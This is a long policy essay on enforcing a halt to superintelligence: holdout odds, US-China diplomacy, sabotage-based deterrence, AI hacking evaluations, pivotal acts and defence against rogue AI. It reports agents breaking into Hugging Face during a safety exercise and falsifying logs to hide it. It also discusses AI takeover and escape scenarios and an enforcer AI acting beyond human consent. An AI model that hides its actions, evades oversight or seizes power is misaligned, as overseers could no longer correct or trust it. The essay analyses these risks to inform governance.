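Nuclear nonproliferation has survived several failures. India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have all built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, though South Africa later dismantled its bombs. That is about one state every 14 years. If holdouts built ASI at the same average rate, the chance that none would succeed within 20 years would be about 24%, which is far too low for people who expect a single ASI to kill everyone.

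The length of a halt matters as well as the number of holdouts. Let p be the chance that a given holdout builds ASI in a given year, n the number of holdouts and t the number of years. If every chance is independent, then

chance of no failure = (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If each of five holdouts has an independent 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance that none succeeds in 20 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1% raises this to about 90%. The table shows how the chance that none of the five succeeds changes with the length of the halt.

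| Length of halt | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 10 years | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 20 years | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

For a 95% chance of 20 years without a failure, p could be no more than about 0.05%. For five years, it could be as high as 0.2%.

If each holdout had a one in twenty chance of starting a serious project in any year, and enforcement stopped four projects out of five, the yearly chance would be 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, enforcement would have to stop 49 out of 50. Of the five states discussed above that faced sanctions or attacks (Iraq, Syria, Libya, Iran and North Korea), only North Korea has the bomb. Four out of five therefore don't have it, but five chosen cases are too few to measure a success rate, and the outcome in Iran is still open.

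The formula assumes that the holdouts' chances of success are independent. A leaked algorithm or a quarrel inside the coalition could help all five at once. If all five always succeeded or failed together, a 1% yearly chance of success would give the halt an 82% chance of lasting 20 years, up from 37%. The chance is higher because their successes would fall in the same years instead of being spread over different ones. But a shared cause could also raise p for every holdout.

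Uncertainty about p also changes the answer. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of no failure in 20 years is about 53%. Most of that 53% comes from the possibility that enforcement is very good and p is only 0.1%. Governments would not know in advance which value was right.

The chance of failure may also rise during the halt as better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and doubles every four years. With five independent holdouts, the chance of no failure is 96% after five years, 88% after ten and 44% after twenty. A short halt would then avoid most of the danger, provided governments used the time to make AI safe or to strengthen their controls.

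All these figures rest on the assumption that any holdout's success would be fatal. If only one ASI in five caused a catastrophe, independently of the others, and five holdouts each had a 1% chance per year of building an ASI, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 20 years would be 82%. Someone who believes only one ASI in five would be catastrophic could therefore accept enforcement that is far too weak for someone who expects every ASI to be fatal.

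That second person also can't rely on inspections improving the way nuclear inspections did. Allison and Herzog note that inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and that governments then gave them wider powers. Other major improvements in detection came after crises. Under a halt on ASI, inspectors could learn from projects they caught early but not from one that succeeded. Governments could give them more practice by secretly setting up harmless clusters and checking how many the inspectors found.

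## What if the holdout is a great power or a company it protects?

Unlike Iraq, Libya and Iran, the United States and China face no opponent far stronger than themselves. Together they control most of the world's AI chips, each has nuclear weapons that can reach the other's cities, and each can veto UN Security Council resolutions. Sanctions on either country would also hurt whoever imposed them. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need, and within months the two governments agreed to a truce.

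Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, home to key suppliers of AI chips, could together slow the growth of American computing power, but chips already installed would keep running. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. For now, governments in the supply chain are more likely to help Washington than to restrain it. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that nine countries, including Japan and South Korea, joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

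China is more exposed to pressure of this kind. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Such controls slow China without force, but they can't stop it. China had roughly 2 million H100e by the end of 2025. At 40% of full speed, these could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough to train a leading 2025 model fifty times. The controls also give Beijing a reason to hurry, because Washington uses them to stay ahead.

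### Companies and the law

A company can hold out only as long as its government lets it. The government can reach its offices, staff, bank accounts and electricity supply, and could close its data centres without any help from AI. Governments can also influence a company without using the law, as the US government did to help Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned in November 2026, and the board said on the 17th that it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board had reversed its position by the 23rd, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors.

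Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the European Union's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly cover models offered in Europe. They might not reach an American company that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratories, and a company could leave the European market rather than obey an order.

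The United States relies mostly on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord is not specifically about ASI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. None of the layers limits a model's capability or the size of a training run, and the accord sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks its promise.

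Congress could change this. Several of the bills under discussion would require independent evaluation of frontier models or reports of serious incidents, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, suspending advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements and permanently banning superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’* says the government could break up companies that violated the ban and imprison their executives for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

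Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless Trump agrees or many Republicans break with him, the American government will probably not restrain its companies by law before his term ends in January 2029.

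### What the companies say they want

Many AI leaders have said that governments should help supervise their work, but WPXI notes that nobody knows how much oversight they would accept. Amodei wants everyone bound to a slower pace but opposes a general halt. OpenAI has proposed raising limits on AI capabilities gradually as safety methods improve, which would still eventually lead to superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to VOA. He called on researchers to depart from the "default path", which does not necessarily mean slowing down.

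Nvidia has the clearest commercial reason to oppose limits on compute, since it sells the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the US government agreed in December 2025 to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the company, expects him to keep arguing against meaningful federal regulation of his business.

A company that paused alone would give its rivals time to catch up, and some of them might be less careful. The US government also makes this argument against slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based cyberattacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The argument gives a company a good reason to refuse to pause alone, but it is a much weaker reason to oppose a law that applies to all American companies and an agreement that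 also covers Chinese ones.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. In both, the stated purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither mentions limits on development.

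The channel was still not operating in mid-November. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the current relationship could accommodate.

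Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

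In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. After the summit he was milder and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). He added that he would not accept rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. A halt on frontier training would almost certainly do that, at least in the short run, because investors have paid for chips and shares expecting much better AI.

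Xi called for closer coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He did not offer to slow down. Beijing, like Washington, has refused to hold back AI development through regulation, and its foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November chip rule. China's position might change if the United States offered a mutual halt, but Washington has shown no sign of doing so.

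Other governments want more. At the UN in September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* says they asked for mandatory testing and for governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also want the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the IAEA, that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain did not. Without the United States and China, the two leading powers, such a body could inspect only a small part of the world's frontier development.

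### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If neither power agrees to stop, each might still deter the other from continuing. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

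Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone controlled ASI could soon develop weapons its rivals could not match, and might even make their nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not trust a promise never to use this power, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. On this argument, a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to begin, or would at least choose less threatening methods.

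In Gan's model of two powers, the only response to cheating was to resume the race. A power could instead sabotage the cheater's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating options, from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the damage it is meant to prevent. The attacker can also stay anonymous, since a government may hold back if it merely expects somebody to wreck its project.

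States can already do much of this. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, note that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Let V be the value a government places on succeeding, c the cost of being sabotaged, and q the chance that its project survives sabotage. Trying is worth more than stopping if

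qV > (1 − q)c

If success is worth twenty times as much as the project a government would lose by failing, the government would try whenever its chance of success was more than about 5%. If its chance were 20%, the penalty for failure would have to be at least a quarter of the value of success to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't deter. A government that protects its project against sabotage has less money and time for research, and everyone else can take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to threaten heavier attacks as a project advances, which raises c. These are good answers if the aim is to gain time, but they are less reassuring if a single success would be fatal, since a state that values success highly enough will accept a great deal of punishment.

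V also depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that thinks it can control ASI sees enormous value in building it, but one that thinks ASI would probably escape control and kill the country's people would not want to build it even without the threat of an attack.

### Detection, red lines and escalation

A rival must notice a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to act against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft agreement, argues a recursion could produce ASI within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. If a rival took two months to discover the recursion and another month to decide and attack, it would succeed only if the project needed more than three months to reach ASI.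 Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments could set an earlier threshold if this one proved too late.

Recognising the line may also be difficult. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. If AI's share of the research at companies such as Anthropic keeps rising gradually, there may be no obvious point at which AI-assisted research becomes fully automated, and foreign spies would have to judge the difference from outside. A redraft of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require American companies to disclose and audit this kind of self-improvement. If China had a similar law and the two governments exchanged the results, each could follow the other's progress much better.

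Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by taking down the American power grid. But a blackout is sudden and obvious. A government that moves towards automated research a few percentage points at a time can tell itself that no single step will provoke an attack.

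A mistake could also start a war. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If American agents did the same to a Chinese data centre, Beijing might take the accident for deliberate sabotage. The planned incident channel could help if it is working by then and China believes the explanation. Even a 2% yearly chance of a mistaken attack would add up to about 18% over ten years.

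Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict, but argue that any race to ASI carries the same risk. They think agreed steps of escalation and more openness about data centres would reduce it. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the idea, but that doesn't show that the added measures would make sabotage safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Under MAIM, governments would therefore need to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable, which would also make it easier for terrorists and thieves to get in.

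Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging than when they made it in September 2025, because Iran still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites. A government whose data centres had just been attacked might well do the same, so attacking could destroy the openness that MAIM needs. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

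### Keeping data centres within the rival's reach

Under Plan A's negotiated agreement, each power would put its new data centres where the other could disable them. If one government expelled the inspectors and began forbidden research, the other could destroy the chips.

The arrangement is closely connected to the plan's preference for adding chips over improving algorithms. Suppose a country's AI programme becomes a hundred times more powerful. If all the gain came from chips, an attack that destroyed 99% of them would return the country to where it started, and it would have to rebuild nearly the whole enlarged stock to recover. If all the gain came from better algorithms, the country would keep them after the attack and would have to replace only its original stock of chips to regain the full hundredfold advantage. Even a hidden 1% of that stock would do as much work as the whole stock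 did before the algorithms improved.

Unlike MAIM in its barest form, Plan A would have inspectors to give warnings that spies might miss, and both governments would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation. But MAIM can begin without a treaty, and its supporters see it as a route to one, because governments that can already sabotage each other have more reason to accept inspection.

Both arrangements depend on a believable threat. By the 2030s, hospitals, banks and factories might rely on the same data centres that a rival would have to destroy. A leader who ordered an attack would do enormous economic damage to a nuclear power and could expect to lose data centres in return. A cheating government might therefore count on its rival to hesitate. It could also copy its best models to hidden chips before it broke the agreement, so that destroying the known sites would not eliminate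 the models.

### Capability or will?

If only one of the two powers wants to stop, it cannot make the other stop without unacceptable consequences. It can restrict chips, raise prices and perhaps sabotage a few projects, but a campaign to keep the other permanently below some level of AI would risk nuclear war. Building a superhuman AI to force the other to stop would carry the same risk, because the rival could treat the attempt itself as an act of war, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

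If both governments want to stop, most of the difficulty disappears, because each can already close its own large data centres and neither needs to defeat the other. They would still have to check each other for secret projects, but the first inspections would need no new technology.

Hostile nuclear powers made such agreements during the Cold War. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, though neither had the power to force this on the other. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors watch. But the treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Both sides had also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a hidden missile could not have decided a war. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to trust because a hidden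 AI project might decide one.

The American and Chinese governments have not yet reached the point where trust in an agreement would be the main problem. Bessent described the American position in the race with China as "we must stay ahead", and Trump says "whoever wins SI wins". American voters are more worried. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates.

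## What would superhuman capability add, and could weaker AI do enough?

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would have to find every dangerous project, disable it without starting a war, prevent its owners from rebuilding, and keep doing this for as long as the danger lasted. The table compares what human institutions could do alone, what they could do with AI like that available in 2026, and what a broadly superhuman system might add.

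| Task | Institutions alone | Institutions with 2026 AI | A broadly superhuman system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every project | Find large data centres and most recorded chips | Search records and images much faster | Might infer hidden sites from faint traces |
| Disable it without a war | Use sanctions, sabotage or bombs | Sabotage weakly defended sites more cheaply | Might cause failures that look accidental |
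| Prevent rebuilding | Withhold chips, but not known methods | Track purchases more closely | Might watch every computer or destroy new chips |
| Keep it up | Renew agreements that may decay | Monitor at lower cost | Might enforce the ban without anyone's continuing consent |

Everything in the last column is conjecture, because nobody has built such a system.

### Finding hidden projects

Much of the search for chips involves comparing sales records, permits and satellite images. AI can speed this up without being very accurate, because people can check its answers. Suppose 10 of 100,000 industrial buildings contain a hidden chip cluster, and an AI flags nine of them along with 1% of the rest. Inspectors would have to visit about 1,000 buildings instead of 100,000, but they would miss one cluster.

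A superhuman system might do better by working out secrets from unprotected information. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats this as an open question. It distinguishes social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which a clever enough person could rediscover. For example, British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before academics published the idea.

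People keep the location of a hidden cluster secret, but a very capable AI might infer it from where engineers travel or what a shell company buys. No AI, however capable, can recover a location from data that contain no trace of it, and sixteen chips bought before anyone kept records might leave almost none. The AI would then need more surveillance, through additional cameras, sensors or access to private computers.

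The same ability could help a holdout. If the coalition suppressed an efficient training method, a holdout with a capable AI might rediscover it without having to steal it. Pruet and colleagues add that discoveries made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to detect from outside.

### Disabling a project

AI systems can already carry out cyberattacks that might help with enforcement. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten runs per model are too few to tell which was better.

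Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 6 of 10 runs. It also completed, in 3 of 10 runs, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. The industrial result is more relevant here because a coalition might want to sabotage a data centre's power or cooling.

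Progress has also been fast. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Task length would grow about threefold in a year at the first rate and about sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether this marked a new, faster trend.

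These tests were easier than a real operation against a secret national project. The models faced no active defenders, began with access to the network, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. A government hiding a forbidden project would probably defend it much better and might disconnect it from the internet.

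Holdouts may also get similar tools within months, since open-weight models have stayed close behind closed ones in hacking ability. A jump as large as Mythos Preview's may take longer to copy. A holdout could use such a model to find and fix its own security weaknesses. If the coalition had stopped improving its models, it would gradually lose its advantage in quality and have to rely on running more copies.

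Better hacking doesn't remove the risk of war either. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A country whose data centre had failed would have the same problem and might blame the wrong government.

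A more capable system might make each attack harder to notice but make discovery much more dangerous. A superhuman system might corrupt a training run so subtly that the holdout never noticed. But if the holdout did notice, it would learn that its rival had a weapon it couldn't match. Pruet and colleagues warn that a country is more likely to start a preventive war if it thinks an opponent is about to gain a decisive advantage.

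### Preventing a return

After a successful attack, the holdout would still know how to build its system. A chip embargo could delay rebuilding, and current AI could help customs officers and investigators notice suspicious purchases. Stopping everyone from ever trying again would be much harder.

Proposals for stopping holdout developers with superhuman AI depend on inventions that nobody knows how to make and that may not be possible. Yudkowsky imagined self-replicating machines that melt chips. One defender of pivotal acts suggested a gentler approach, in which an AGI helps people make fast computer emulations of the best human thinkers. Thousands of these emulated people would watch AI projects around the world and intervene before any became dangerous.

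Keeping controls in place for decades depends partly on cost. In Gan's model of two rival powers, halving the cost of monitoring made cooperation worthwhile throughout a 36-month pause. AI that analysed inspection data could plausibly halve that cost, even if it were no better than a human analyst. But it could not make a new president want to keep the agreement.

A superhuman system might make the greatest difference by continuing to enforce the ban after governments changed their minds. That is also a good reason not to build one, since people who discovered that the ban was mistaken or abusive might be unable to end it.

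### More capable than whom?

To stop a holdout, the coalition needs to be more capable than the holdout, and that may take much less than superhuman AI. Plan A's covert project, for example, has about one four-hundredth of the world's compute. If the coalition used 1% of the world's chips to search for hidden projects, it would be searching with about four times all the compute the covert project has. If both sides had equally good models, the coalition could run far more AI analysts to find the project than the project could run to stay hidden.

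The value of this advantage in numbers is uncertain. Pruet and colleagues ask whether even ten times the compute would let a country make discoveries decisively faster, and say better evidence is needed. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, 400 times the compute makes research only 20 times as fast.

Planning may benefit even less. Suppose a planner chooses among b options at every step and examines all possible sequences of d steps. The number of sequences is

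bᵈ

With 400 times a holdout's compute, the coalition can look ln(400) / ln(b) steps further ahead, where b is the number of options at each step. That is about five extra steps with three options, but fewer than three with ten. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, which are moves that look good until their consequences appear several steps later. A few extra steps could reveal some of these traps. But a holdout with a better planning method might look further ahead than the coalition while using far fewer chips.

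A coalition with more compute is therefore safest while the two sides' models are of similar quality. If the holdout ignores the limits everyone else accepts, it may eventually build a system that can outwit any number of weaker ones. The coalition's advantage in numbers is useful only if it finds and stops the holdout's project before then.

An AI could also be superhuman at one task but unable to do much else. AlphaGo reached this level at the board game Go in 2016, but it could only play Go. Pruet and colleagues call systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas "spiky AI", and cite cybersecurity as an example. An AI that was superhuman only at finding flaws in data-centre software could still be very useful to enforcers.

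Pruet and colleagues note that recent general-purpose models' abilities in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to improve together. If this continues, a coalition might be unable to train a much better hacking model without also making a much better AI researcher, which would break the rules it was trying to enforce.

### Getting a trustworthy system first

To rely on a superhuman enforcer, a developer would have to build it, know that it was trustworthy, and use it before anyone else built a dangerous system. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. The last two also conflict, because careful testing takes time and, as Critch warned, frightened rivals would hurry. A developer that cut testing to stay ahead could cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

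Some researchers hope that early AGIs could solve the alignment problem for later ones. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. Weaker systems might not be able to solve it quickly, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need early systems that were already aligned or a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and would be hard to verify.

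Yudkowsky adds that people could not check a pivotal plan that a superhuman AI proposed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) disagrees in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

For enforcement, this depends on the task. If an AI says that a warehouse contains a secret cluster, an inspector can go and look, even if nobody understands how the AI found it. But nobody could safely test a plan to release self-replicating machines into the atmosphere. Different people could each check one small step of such a plan, but *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) argues that this probably wouldn't work, because following a complicated argument can require a new way of thinking that nobody can learn from one small piece of it.

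Even a trustworthy system would leave open who governs afterwards. Christiano points out that any group strong enough to restrict powerful computers against everyone's wishes could also dictate the rest of the world's politics. Existing governments would rightly see such a group as a threat to their survival, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

A comment on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests distinguishing pivotal acts that aim to control the world forever from those that aim to prevent any other AGI from doing so for the foreseeable future. Preventing a takeover may be much easier. But if the group doing it has overwhelming power, everyone else has to trust it not to do more.

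Defenders of pivotal acts answer that slower routes fail too. If alignment works but nobody stops the spread of AGI, more and more people may gain self-improving systems, and eventually one of them may cause a disaster. Some defenders also argue that a developer that can stop every competitor should take this as evidence that others are close behind and that regulation has already failed. On that view, waiting for a better political process would waste the only chance to stop them.

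This argument is reasonable for a developer who is already in that position and knows its system is aligned, but much weaker as a reason to try to get there. Christiano says that an international policy to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but that its chance of success is still much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity. If he is right, a plan that relies on superhuman AI should not replace ordinary politics just because politics will probably fail.

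### Many smaller contributions

Christiano replies more generally that no single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as insecure computers to take over or profitable work that nobody is doing. If other AIs have already secured the computers and taken the work, an unaligned AI has fewer ways to gain power quickly.

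Several modest improvements can add up. If five independent measures each cut the remaining risk by 30%, a 50% risk would fall to about 8%. The measures would probably not be independent, because one clever system might get around several of them in the same way.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that law-abiding AIs can use up free energy only in the legal parts of the economy. An AI willing to steal money, blackmail people or break into servers would still find many opportunities.

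Christiano's reply also depends on progress being gradual enough for weaker aligned systems to help before anyone builds an overwhelming one. The critical review discusses a model he once favoured, in which AI capability x grows according to

dx/dt = x²

The solution is x = 1 / (T − t), which rises without limit as time t approaches T. If a second developer follows the same path six months later, the leader is 1 + 6 / (T − t) times as capable, with time measured in months. The leader is twice as capable six months before T and seven times as capable one month before. Smooth progress can therefore still give one developer a decisive lead, although the world would have more warning.

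The review suggests the change might be more sudden. An AI designed specifically for self-improvement could start out worse than other systems, then overtake them by improving much faster. A holdout that found such a design might not need much compute, and the coalition's many weaker systems would have little time to respond.

Christiano is also not very optimistic about governments. In 2019 he thought there was about an even chance that humanity would respond well to a new and very large danger, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. His argument therefore supports using weaker AI to reduce risk, but it doesn't show that a halt would succeed. A strict halt would also rule out some of the help he expects, because that help would come from aligned systems more capable than today's.

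### Defence after a dangerous system exists

If enforcement failed, defenders might still stop the dangerous system from doing harm. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting vital American infrastructure from a future ASI. If such protection worked everywhere, it would also help against hostile states and criminals using AI, and even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's existence. Holdouts would be much less dangerous, so nobody would need to find them all.

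In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first. They want the United States to prepare to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. This would be sensible even under a halt, but it is less ambitious than defeating an ASI.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether aligned AI could defend against another AI capable of taking over the world. The defender would have to obey the law while the attacker ignored it. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but could not freely enter anyone else's. An AI police force could act only within its own country and only after a crime. An AI army that acted abroad might start a war.

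The defender must also succeed in every domain where one defeat would be enough for a takeover. Within a domain, several imperfect defences can work well together. If three independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% get past all three. But if there are five such domains and the defence has a 95% chance of holding in each, it has only a 77% chance of holding in all five. According to the post, the overall balance is uncertain, and the danger might remain even if alignment were solved.

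Once a hostile AI had spread around the world, the emergency measures would be desperate. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken a pulse tenfold, so many data centres might survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the operation for a first strike.
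- Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. But the network has many alternative routes, and people would lose communications they needed to respond.
- Specialised AI could hunt the hostile system across computer networks. Nobody knows whether this would work against a sophisticated opponent, and the hunter might itself escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation therefore matters most. Christiano similarly concedes that if very powerful unaligned systems were already running in a data centre, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control.

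Both judgements concern systems much more powerful than any holdout would have at first. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because he assumes the AI has already spread or soon will. If inspectors found a less capable system while it was still confined to one building, cutting the power might be enough.
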